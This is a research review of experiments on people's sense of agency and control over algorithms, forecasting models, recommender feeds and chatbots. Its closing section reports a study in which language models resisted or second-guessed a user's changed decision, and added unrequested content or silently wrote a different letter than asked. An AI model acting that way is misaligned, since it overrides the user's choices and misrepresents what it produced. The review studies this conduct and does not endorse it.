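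| Condition | Control rating, experiment 1 | Control rating, experiment 2 | Estimated ÷ true interval, experiment 1 | Estimated ÷ true interval, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby could only watch | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby could also act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People reported feeling less control when Bobby could act, even on trials where they had stopped the circle themselves. However, their sense of agency, as measured by binding, increased. Across both experiments, the evidence that Bobby lowered ratings was overwhelming, while the evidence that he strengthened binding only just reached the usual threshold for taking an effect seriously. Binding also did not differ significantly between trials where Bobby could act and trials where he could only watch, which weakens the claim that his ability to act caused the increase.

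Le and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when somebody else could also act. They suggest that people wonder what Bobby will do, and that this interferes with their own decision. The lower ratings may also have been accurate. When a participant worked alone, the circle never stopped unless she pressed the key, so pressing it in time raised the chance of stopping the circle by nearly 100 percentage points. With Bobby there, about 30% of circles would have stopped without her, so pressing the key raised the chance by only about 70 points, even though the key worked as well as before. Both explanations fit the finding that ratings hardly changed when Bobby could only watch. Testing people with a partner that they believed could act, but that never did, would help separate the two explanations.

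Le and colleagues propose two possible explanations for the stronger binding. People who could have left the job to Bobby may have experienced pressing the key as more of a choice, or the brain may work harder to distinguish its own actions from a partner's. The researchers had made no prediction about binding, so both explanations need to be tested in another experiment.

Results from other experiments with artificial partners are more consistent for ratings than for binding. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, found that people reported less control whether they believed the partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot lowered ratings but a mechanical pump did not. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, an experiment with 28 people,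 time estimates indicated that the sense of agency fell sharply when the partner was a servomotor, the opposite of what happened with Bobby.

Bobby may also have seemed more like a person than most software does. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, quotes the researchers' explanation that Bobby would supposedly feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle. The study had no human partner for comparison.

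### Answering the machine's questions

People who write with AI usually have far more power over the result than someone stopping a circle. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025), 12 Japanese participants replied to formal emails. They wrote six replies without AI, six by prompting a language model for a draft, and six with a system called ResQ, which read the incoming email and turned its requests into multiple-choice questions. If the email asked the participant to join a committee, for instance, ResQ might show "Would you be willing to take on the role?" and the participant might click "yes". ResQ then drafted the reply.

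ResQ users could override nearly everything. They could ignore the questions, add their own answers, choose the tone and length, and type further instructions. Before sending, they could edit the draft or have the system write a new one. Participants who prompted the model could also edit and regenerate their drafts.

The 12 participants nevertheless reported less agency and less control with ResQ than with prompting or no AI, and they agreed closely. They also worked faster and with less effort. Independent evaluators rated the ResQ emails higher than those written without AI and about the same as those written by prompting.

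Part of this result follows from what the questions asked. Miura and colleagues measured agency by asking participants whether they felt that they were the ones who wrote the responses, and someone who clicked "yes" four times and pressed send is right to say that she didn't write them. The lower ratings of control over the content are harder to explain this way, because participants could have changed every word.

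ResQ selected the points a reply had to cover and the answers to offer, while participants who used prompting had to work these out themselves. That may be why ResQ users felt less control. But they also typed less, and the experiment can't separate the effects of taking less initiative and making less effort.

In a field study, eight people used ResQ for their own formal emails over five days. Three reported less agency and control. One said he had gone from author to editor, and another compared the work to an assembly line. The other five reported no change. Members of this group explained that the emails concerned them closely, that they checked the drafts carefully, or that they replaced words they would not normally use. In the controlled experiment, participants were instead answering other people's emails in assigned roles. Perhaps people keep their sense of agency if the goal is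 their own and they use their power to edit, but eight interviews are too few to establish this. One participant feared that she might eventually stop reviewing what she sent.

### Losing to a machine, and hearing its reasons

People's sense of agency can also fall when their actual control hasn't changed. *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which people played a visual reasoning game against what they believed was an AI. The researchers told them they had won or lost and showed them made-up times. Those who "lost" rated their sense of agency at 4.06 on average, compared with 5.00 for those who "won". They were also less confident in their ability at the task (3.30 compared with 3.63). Their general self-efficacy was no lower, and they were not significantly more anxious about AI.

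These figures are second-hand and should be treated with caution. The summary describes the difference in agency as a 19% reduction, but the experiment compared winners with losers. Without a group that heard no result, it can't show whether losing lowered the sense of agency or winning raised it. The summary also doesn't mention a human opponent, so losing to a person might have had the same effect. Participants competed against the AI and couldn't overrule it, so the result concerns their confidence in themselves more than their control over a system. Still, an officer who repeatedly sees the model outperform her may come to doubt her overrides, even if the bank honours every one.

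Explaining an automated system's choices may restore some of people's sense of control. *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a preprint, reports a simulated autonomous driving experiment in which automation reduced people's ratings of control and explanations partly restored them. Combining "proximal" and "distal" explanations, roughly the reason for the immediate manoeuvre and the larger purpose behind it, worked best. Explanations helped less when participants had stated an intention and the outcome did not match it.

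An explanation alone gives the driver no new way to change the car's course, so it adds to her control only if she uses it to decide when to intervene. The exception in the preprint is reassuring because people who had said what they wanted and got something else were harder to placate with an explanation.

### Choosing the goal, carrying out the action, or holding a veto

Of the three, choosing what will happen seems to matter most to people's reports of agency. In the ghost game, people who chose the direction felt they had caused the movement even though the computer carried it out, but people who only started the computer did not. In the aircraft task, ratings dropped as soon as the computer picked the heading, before it took over any of the manual work. There is some support even from binding. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* cites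 an experiment in which binding was stronger when people freely chose among four keys than when a person or a robot told them which to press.

Participants in these experiments chose the means more than the goal, because the experimenters had already decided that they should avoid the other aircraft or collect points. None of these experiments compared people who set their own aims with people who were given them, and the email field study provides only a hint that setting one's own aims would make a difference.

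Carrying out the action also contributes to the sense of agency, since participants in the aircraft task felt less agency once they no longer entered the heading themselves. It is unclear how much this matters compared with choosing, because Berberian and colleagues automated the steps in a fixed order and nobody chose a heading for the computer to enter.

The evidence on vetoes is the most limited. In the aircraft task, people could press a button to approve the computer's plan but had little ability to replace it. In the email experiment, they could replace everything but were not required to. Having the final say did not make up for losing the earlier steps in either case. Experiments with adjustable forecasts better test what people gain from being able to change a system's answer. Steering a creative tool while it works is a different kind of control.

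A loan officer would therefore probably feel more responsible for a decision if she read the file and decided herself, then had the software carry out her decision, than if she approved the model's recommendation with one click. Her formal powers could be the same in both cases. None of these experiments addresses whether applicants would get better decisions.

### Why a momentary feeling is not evidence of helplessness

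We can't tell from these studies whether a low agency rating is the beginning of learned helplessness, because none of them had a second stage like Hiroto's, in which a working control replaces the useless one. Berberian and colleagues could have added one by having participants press the approval button for an hour, then giving them a wrong heading and a working scroll wheel. Participants who had felt little agency might still have corrected the heading at once.

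The aircraft task suggests that the sense of agency can recover quickly. Each participant went through the four levels of automation in random order, so many must have moved from more automation to less. Their ratings still followed the level they were working at, which would be surprising if earlier automation had a strong lasting effect. Losing to the supposed AI also affected people's confidence in that task but not their general self-efficacy, and in the 1978 theory of helplessness, global beliefs are the ones that spread to other situations. Both findings cover only minutes in a laboratory, and neither rules out a slower effect from years of approving a model's decisions.

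Binding seems especially unsuited to detecting such an effect, because a person's estimate of a fraction of a second is weak evidence of whether she generally believes that her actions matter. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* compared binding with questionnaire scores for sense of agency. It found no significant relationship, either in the whole sample of just over 80 people or among the patients, who made up about half of it.

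Behaviour can also be misleading. Participants stopped the circle on about 82% of trials when they worked alone and on 66% to 68% when Bobby could act. This drop does not necessarily mean they were becoming passive, because Bobby stopped some circles before participants could, and waiting was a sensible way to lose fewer points.

A strong sense of agency does not rule out helplessness either. Madary, in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*, notes that the feeling sometimes arises when it should not and is sometimes missing when it should be there. The sense of agency is also hard to study in people who have given up, because binding can be measured only when someone acts. Le and colleagues could therefore analyse only the trials on which participants acted, and an officer who no longer overrides anything provides no such trials.

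## Experiments that let people adjust or overrule an algorithm

Participants in the aircraft task could approve the computer's heading but could not enter a better one. In forecasting experiments, participants can change an algorithm's answer, sometimes only slightly, and they earn more if the final answer is accurate. The researchers mostly wanted to overcome algorithm aversion, so they measured whether people would use the algorithm. Their results also show how much control people ask for and how they use it.

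### Predicting test scores

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how 20 real high school students had done on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and estimated the student's percentile, or rank out of 100 among test-takers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts, and participants knew that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

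The first study took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, who could earn a bonus of up to $5. They received the full bonus if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles. Before forecasting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus for all 20 students. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. In the second study, 816 online workers did the same task for a bonus of up to 50 cents, with tighter limits on changes.

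| Study | Changes participants could make if they chose the model | Share who chose the model | Average change they made, in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | – |
| First | Any forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.71 |
| First | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 5.29 |
| Second | None | 47% | – |
| Second | Any forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |
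| Second | Any forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Second | Any forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |

Another group in the first study saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, so they did not face that choice. They changed the forecasts by 8.18 percentiles on average.

In both studies, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than people who could not. They did better because more of them chose to use the model, and people who relied on their own forecasts were much more likely to be badly wrong. The adjustments themselves often made the model's forecasts worse.

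The result for the 2-percentile limit is surprising. If people wanted control in order to correct the model's mistakes, they should have valued a limit of 10 percentiles far more than a limit of 2, which allows almost no correction. If a participant moved every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction, the model's average error would fall from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and both errors earned the same 20-cent bonus. For a typical set of students, then, even perfect use of this control would not have increased the bonus, but offering it raised the share of participants choosing the model by 21 percentage points.

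The amount of control may still matter somewhat. With about 200 people in each group, the data are compatible with a real drop of up to about 12 points when the limit tightens from 10 percentiles to 2. Dietvorst and colleagues also did not test limits below 2 percentiles, or above 10 except in the group with free use.

Part of the result has a less psychological explanation. Participants could leave an adjustable model's forecasts alone, so it was never worse than a fixed one, and anyone undecided between the model and her own judgment had a reason to choose the adjustable model. But for this to explain the whole increase, about a fifth of the participants would have to have been almost exactly undecided. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts and cared much less about how much. This differs from Langer's illusion of control over a lottery because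 participants could change the forecasts and had to type out a sentence stating the limit before they began.

People were also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they could adjust them. In another experiment, the adviser was either an algorithm or a person, and some participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles. Being able to do so raised the share who used the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the person's from 21% to 41%. People seem to want a say in any advice they have to commit to in advance.

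### More satisfied, but no more accurate

In the first two studies, people chose a method before trying it. In the third, 818 online workers completed a round of 10 forecasts using an assigned method. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely.

People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method than people who could not, and those with a limit were about as satisfied as those without one. But the unchanged model was the most accurate method in this round, and it was significantly better than free adjustment. The people with the most control therefore had the worst forecasts and were among the most satisfied. (The cost was small, at about one cent of bonus.)

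Participants then saw how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round. They could use the model alone, their own judgment alone, or an adjustable version of the model. For participants who had started with the unchanged model, the researchers chose at random whether to offer limited or free adjustment. Those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors, so the limit seems to have prevented some mistakes.

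| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, freely adjustable | 20.25 |
| Own judgment alone | 24.50 |

Dietvorst and colleagues made a stronger claim about satisfaction in an earlier draft of the paper, reporting that only the people who could not adjust the model became significantly less satisfied after learning how large their errors were. If true, this would be useful to designers but also worrying, because people who don't mind errors have less reason to look for them. The researchers left this analysis out of the published article and put the ratings in a supplement. Participants had also read about two other methods before they gave the second set of ratings, which may have changed their answers.

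The draft also describes an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers. The share choosing the model was 47% when they could not change its forecasts, 75% when they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks, and 77% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. The last group was no more accurate than the people who could change nothing, even though far more of its members chose the model. Some of them chose the model and then changed its forecasts so much that they lost the benefit of using it.

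### Bike rentals, with and without a view of the model

Participants in these studies knew how accurate the model was but not how it worked. They might have asked for less control if they had understood it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people who forecast how many bikes a scheme would rent out in a given hour. Average demand was 190 bikes an hour, and the model's average error was about 80.

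Roughly a third of the participants could not change the model's forecasts, a third could change them by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them by any amount. The model added up a separate effect for each of six features, such as temperature and time of day. About half of each group saw a graph of each effect, to show them how the model worked.

Only the first two groups had to choose whether to use the model. Among people who could not change its forecasts, 51.1% chose it, compared with 73.9% of those who could change them by up to 50 bikes. This closely matches the results for test scores. Seeing the graphs made little difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

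| Average error, in bikes | Saw how the model worked | Did not see | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not change the forecasts | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Could change them by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Could change them freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |
| All | 108.8 | 115.9 | 112.3 |

Both groups who could change the forecasts made significantly smaller errors than the group who could not, and they did not differ significantly from each other. People who saw the graphs did slightly better at every level of control, but the difference was not significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so their experiment can't show that transparency is useless. It also tested a weak form of transparency, since participants saw general graphs before they knew that they would have to choose, and got no explanation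 of any particular forecast.

The replication supports the claim that adjustable models attract more users but did not test whether a tiny adjustment is enough. A change of 50 bikes is more than a quarter of average demand and can correct a large part of the model's typical error.

It also gives a more hopeful picture of how people use an override. Every group's average error was larger than the model's, but 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Some were presumably lucky over 20 forecasts. Still, an override is meant for people who can improve on an algorithm's answer after seeing it, and a group average doesn't show whether there are any.

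### Giving people discretion early

An employer who lets staff overrule an algorithm also has to decide when they may start. A bank, for example, could let a new loan officer overrule its model from her first day or only after six months. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) describes an experiment on this question by Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong, with 161 participants. HRD's *AI made better with a human touch* explains that participants did a series of online tasks in which they could use an AI tool's output or override it and rely on their own intuition.

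According to HR Dive, people who could overrule the AI early became more motivated and better able to handle complex tasks, while delaying this power seemed to reduce motivation. People who had both this early power and incentive pay were also more likely to put effort into getting the final decision right. Ma suggests that they came to better understand how the system reached its decisions.

The accounts describe participants as "empowered", but the word seems to refer to the control researchers gave them rather than to a score on a psychological empowerment scale like Spreitzer's. The university's account uses it to mean being able to overrule the AI, and Scoop's *Study Explores Value Of Autonomy Over AI* uses "empower" for giving staff the final say. HR Dive writes that participants "felt empowered" but mentions no measure of that feeling.

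HR Dive gives no effect sizes either, so the benefit could be large or trivial. People who could overrule the AI from the start may also have learned more because they had more chances to practise, rather than because early trust motivated them. If so, a bank could get much of the benefit by having new officers practise on old files whose outcomes it knows.

People given discretion do not always make an effort. In an online experiment in the working paper *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, participants made predictions with AI advice, and some had full autonomy over how much weight to give it. They tended to stay close to the weights they started with. The tasks were different, so this doesn't refute the Auckland result, but it shows that people can have a control without exercising it. If users leave most settings alone, whoever chooses the starting values has most of the effective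 control.

### When people prefer to give control up

People do not always want the final say. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which about 210 people each compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each adviser either made the decision for them or gave advice they could reject, and offered either a high or a low benefit. The benefit was an expected return of 21% or 3% in the investment experiments, and a match accuracy of 95% or 75% in the dating experiment.

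Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how many points preference moved towards the algorithm when it offered the higher benefit, and when it left the final say to the user.

| Decision | Higher benefit | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| Investing £1 of real money | 2.04 | No significant effect |
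| Choosing a date, imagined | 1.30 | 1.70 |

For investments, people cared mainly about the return. Schaap and colleagues found no significant effect of control for either adviser when participants had real money to invest. For dating, having the final say mattered more than accuracy. An investor can judge the result by the return, which nearly everyone wants to be higher, but only the person going on the date can say what would make it a good one. The right to refuse a date therefore also lets that person supply information the algorithm lacks.

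The comparison between money and dating is not quite fair, because the benefit on offer was arguably larger for investing. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only moderately better than 75%. The real stakes were also tiny, since a participant without control lost only the chance to cancel a £1 investment. Many people who would accept that would object to an algorithm investing their pension without asking them.

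Risk seems to matter as well. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much agency they would feel with each, on a five-point scale. Their statistical model predicts a rating of 3.4 for a robot that the user steers by remote control, 2.5 for one that acts by itself after the user has taught it, and 1.5 for one that the manufacturer programmed to act by itself. A robot steered by a stranger scored about as low as the manufacturer's, unless the participant trusted the stranger.

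For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred one of the two robots that acted by themselves. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and they ranked the fully autonomous one last. They were happy to give up some control over a chore if little could go wrong, so they did not rank the robots only by how much agency each would give them.

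Yang and colleagues infer that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. This fits the ghost game, in which people felt responsible for a movement when their instruction had determined it. But participants read that the user who taught her robot could also take over with a controller if she was unhappy with its behaviour, so they may have valued the teaching, the override or both. They had only read about the robots, and most were young women with at least some college education, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a frail or disabled person would want from a robot at home.

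These preferences complicate the case for overrides. They fit Buijsman and colleagues' argument that people often give up control of one task to pursue larger goals, and a system that requires users to confirm everything would give them more control than they want. Being able to take back control of the decision later also matters, but these experiments did not examine that.

### What the experiments measured

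Researchers in this area often describe their results in terms of control or agency, but most of their measurements are of something else.

| Experiments | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | How far people could change the model | Use of the model, size of changes, errors, satisfaction, confidence |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Limits on changes, view of the model | Use of the model, errors |
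| Auckland study | Early or late discretion, incentive pay | Motivation, effort, learning, as the press accounts describe them |
| Schaap and colleagues | Final say, benefits, human or algorithm | Preference |
| Yang and colleagues | Type of robot, risk of the task | Expected sense of agency, preference |

The forecasting experiments are fairly good evidence about effective control. The researchers knew what the model would have predicted and what the right answer was, so they could see how far people moved the forecasts and whether the changes made them more accurate. But they did not ask participants how much influence they thought they had. The "desire for some control" was inferred from people's choices, which don't directly measure perceived control. Satisfaction is an even less direct measure, since people can be satisfied with a method because it is pleasant, easy or familiar.

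None of these experiments measured learned helplessness. Hiroto randomly assigned some students a working control and then tested them for helplessness, but they were controlling a noise, not an algorithm.

The third study of test scores comes closest, because it had a second round in which everybody could have control. Of the people who had been stuck with the unchanged model, only 12% chose to use it alone in the second round, and the rest chose a method that let them use their own judgment. Among people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it alone. A round without control seems to have made people more eager for control, the opposite of what we would expect if it had made them helpless.

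This result is reassuring but not conclusive. The people with the unchanged model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how inaccurate their forecasts would be, which alone might explain why more of them wanted to try. Unlike Hiroto's passive students, they had also never tried a control and found it useless, because they knew from the start that they could change nothing. Ten forecasts of strangers' test scores are also not a prolonged bad experience. Finally, the second round explicitly listed control as an option, while an office worker may have to notice for herself that her override has started to work.

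A proper test would need two stages. In the first, each participant would use an algorithm with a working override, an override that the system ignored, or no override. In the second, everyone would have a working override and receive a recommendation that they could recognize as wrong. The researchers would first ask whether participants had noticed the error, then check whether they corrected it. Only those who noticed the error and let it stand, even though correcting it was easy and earned them money, would look helpless.

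### A real need, or a cheap way to win acceptance

People can draw opposite lessons from the finding that 2 percentiles of control worked about as well as 10.

On a generous reading, letting people make small adjustments meets a real need. People dislike committing to a judgment they can't change, whether it comes from a machine or a person, but a little influence is enough to make the commitment acceptable. The participants knew the limit on their adjustments, the model was usually better than they were, and their pay depended on accuracy, so it was in their interest to accept the model. Many would have earned less if their only choice had been to use it unchanged or not at all.

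A suspicious reading is that a company can get people to use its algorithm by giving them a control that changes almost nothing, and that they will be as satisfied as if they had real power. The advice that Dietvorst and colleagues give to managers offers some support for this. They warn that employees who must use an algorithm's forecasts unchanged may "become dissatisfied or push for a change", and they recommend limited adjustment as more palatable. But pushing for a change might have been a more effective form of control for the employees than making small adjustments.

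The experiments don't show which of these readings is right, because in all of them the model was better than most participants. Accepting it therefore benefited both the participants and anyone who wanted them to use it. Testing a model that was worse than its users would settle the question. If a 2-percentile adjustment also persuaded people to adopt that model, the adjustment would win acceptance whether or not people should use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues say that people may be unwilling to use a far less accurate algorithm, but they did not test one. Whether greater use turns into overreliance also depends on whether the model is better than its users.

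The effect of limiting adjustments also depends on whether users know something that the algorithm does not. In the test-score task, users had the same nine facts as the algorithm, so they could add little, and a tight limit mostly prevented harm. Many professionals have information that the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors, while their small ones did not help. A tight limit in those companies would have allowed only the small adjustments.

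Limits also work differently when the outcome is a yes or a no. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who score below 60 out of 100, and the loan officer may move any score by up to 2 points. She has complete control over applicants who score from 58 to just under 62, and none over anybody else. If 5% of applicants fall in that range, her average contingency is 0.05. Her override can't help an applicant with a score of 40 and a good explanation for his missed payments, even if she is satisfied with the power it gives her. The bank would give her more effective control by letting her change a few scores a month by any amount, although she would need to choose the right ones.

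## Retraining and redirecting AI systems, and controls that do little

In the forecasting experiments, people who changed a number saw the result immediately. Many corrections to everyday AI systems take effect later or out of sight, so it is hard for users to tell whether a control works.

### Where a correction acts

| What the correction changes | Example | When it takes effect | How the user can tell |
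|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Rewriting a sentence in a draft | At once | She sees the result |
| The current conversation | Telling a chatbot to keep its answers short | From the next reply, usually until the conversation ends | She can check each reply |
| Stored preferences | Marking a video as unwanted, or deleting a chatbot's saved note about her | In later recommendations or conversations | Only by noticing what stops appearing |
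| The model itself | Giving an answer a thumbs-down | Weeks or months later, if the developer uses the rating | Almost never |

Rewriting a chatbot's sentence is an override, and telling it to be brief is a redirection. Changing a user's stored preferences and changing the model both count as retraining, but only changing the model affects everybody.

People seem to value corrections they can see. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) reports that participants kept a feeling of control when they could adjust or reverse an AI's edits. One liked moving a slider instead of repeatedly asking for a better version. The feeling was limited because participants could adjust an edit only as far as the slider went, and some also wanted to decide whether the AI should step in at all.

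When a correction takes effect slowly, people have to guess whether it worked. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people shape their recommendations, 21 participants reported marking posts as "Not interested", far more than used any other explicit form of feedback. One speculated that the platform adjusts gradually and needs consistent feedback. That may be true, but believing it also makes it hard to tell when the button does nothing, because a user who still sees unwanted posts can always conclude that she hasn't clicked enough.

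### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran the best-known test of such buttons in 2022. In *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers used a tool that recorded their YouTube recommendations and let them click "Stop Recommending" on a video. Mozilla compared four of YouTube's own controls in a randomised experiment. It counted a recommendation as bad if research assistants or a machine-learning model judged that it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected.

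| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

The "Not interested" button was the least effective, although its name best described what people wanted. If 20 of a user's next 1,000 recommendations would have resembled a video she rejected, pressing the button would cut that to about 18, a difference she could not realistically notice.

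Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people, many of whom felt that the controls changed nothing. Mozilla agreed with them in its summary, but this slightly contradicts its own experiment, in which every control had some effect. One participant complained that the effect on the algorithm didn't seem to last long.

According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*, a YouTube spokesperson said that Mozilla had misunderstood the tools, which stop a particular video or channel and not a whole topic. This would explain why blocking a channel worked best, and would mean that many of the failures Mozilla counted were the tools working as designed. But a user who rejects a video about somebody eating silica gel presumably objects to more than that one video, and if she can't use the button to say so, she has less control than she thinks. The volunteers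 had also signed up to help scrutinise YouTube, so their complaints may not be typical, and the figures describe YouTube as it was in 2022.

### TikTok's button in 2026

A newer test found a button with a much stronger effect. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app and copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts, which could then behave differently from the same starting point. The researchers could therefore see what a feed would have looked like if the button had not been pressed, which an ordinary user can't find out.

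The accounts first searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched videos on that topic. Over the next 200 videos, the topic made up between 38% and 44.5% of the feed. For accounts that had shown no interest, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and sports betting made up 1.5% each.

In a preliminary experiment with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them got 30.5% cooking videos in the next stage. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped every cooking video and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one as "Not Interested". The 4.75% was not significantly different from the share for accounts that had never shown interest in cooking. In the main experiment, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs and about equally well in the other five.

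The button therefore gives users real control if they can find it. TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues suspect that some users don't know it exists. Their test accounts were far more persistent than most people, marking every video on the topic among 200, and they didn't like videos, follow accounts or do most other things that real users do. Kaplan and colleagues accept that people who say the button didn't work for them may also be right, because a statistically clear reduction can still be smaller than someone expected.

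The last stage of the experiment is harder to interpret. Some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. In 11 of 15 runs, accounts that had previously skipped the topic then got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. This happened in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and present it as a limit on users' control. But the accounts had watched the videos in full, not just stopped rejecting them. If a person did this because she had become interested in cooking again, the feed would be responding to her correctly.

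With sports betting, the same response could be harmful. Someone trying to stop gambling may press "Not Interested" on Monday, then watch a betting video on Friday because she can't resist it. The feed can follow either her considered decision or her latest lapse. A setting that blocked the topic until she deliberately removed the block would give her more control over herself, although she would have less immediate control over the feed on Friday.

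### Settings that do nothing

People may not notice when a control does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, studied this with interviews and an online experiment. Participants browsed a social media feed, sometimes with a setting that appeared to adjust it. They were more satisfied when a setting was present, whether or not it worked. A "popularity" slider that only shuffled the posts raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale.

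When the feed did not match what they had asked for, participants often blamed themselves, whether the settings worked or were random. This might be the most troubling result, because users who think they set the slider wrongly have no reason to complain to the company. In their study of people's own feeds, Vaccaro and colleagues found that using the existing controls made little difference to satisfaction. People often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

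The effect on satisfaction was much smaller in a later experiment by a team that included Vaccaro. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, recruited from a random sample of American households and analysed data from 762 people. Each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, some a placebo slider that showed a random seventh of the feed at each position, some a button that only swapped the first two threads, and some no setting.

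Hsu and colleagues estimate that providing a setting increased satisfaction by 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, with a 96% probability that the true increase is below 0.45 points. Follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users also found a small effect.

Only 28% of people with the placebo slider used it, and only 32% of those with the working version did. Among people who used the placebo, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and this made them slightly more satisfied. The working slider had a similar effect. Because participants chose whether to use the slider, those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not capture.

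An unused feed slider had no clear benefit, unlike the stop button in the noise experiment that Singer and Glass describe. But reading other people's tweets for a minute is far less unpleasant than hearing loud noise. If an AI system frightens or exhausts its users, an override may help them even when they don't use it, as the stop button did.

Wider evidence also suggests that people are less prone to an illusion of control than Langer's lottery experiment implies. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and finds that having a choice rarely makes people feel more likely to get the outcome they want unless it actually makes that outcome more likely.

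These results make it less plausible that companies can keep users happy with buttons that do nothing. But in the newer experiment, people who used the real slider and people who used the fake one felt almost equally in control, and the real slider's users were right about having control only by luck.

### Changing direction in a conversation

A chatbot seems easier to correct than a feed, because a user can say exactly what she wants and read the reply. But the chatbot also uses the earlier conversation, which may conflict with what she wants now. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when a user changes her mind.

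Yang first tested six language models. In the main scenario, each model spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The simulated executive then asked for a letter that went against the position the conversation had reached, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. The models produced a usable letter in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models received the same requests without any earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130.

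Of the 197 letters produced, 71 departed from the instruction by including changes that nobody had asked for, such as an apology. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 included the email as requested, 45 included no email, and 36 included one that said something else, typically that the company was pausing its plan to go public. The cases were deliberately awkward, and the user never explained the change of mind, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

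The next experiment tested how people react to such responses. The 360 participants imagined they had put $10,000 into a startup, and they worked with an AI assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. After another investor pulled out, the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. All the assistant's replies came from a script that differed between six groups.

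| How the assistant responded | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter suspending the investment | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | – | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reason | 47% | – | 53% |
| Questioned the decision without citing it | 55% | – | 45% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 61% | – | 39% |
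| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 60% | – | 40% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% |

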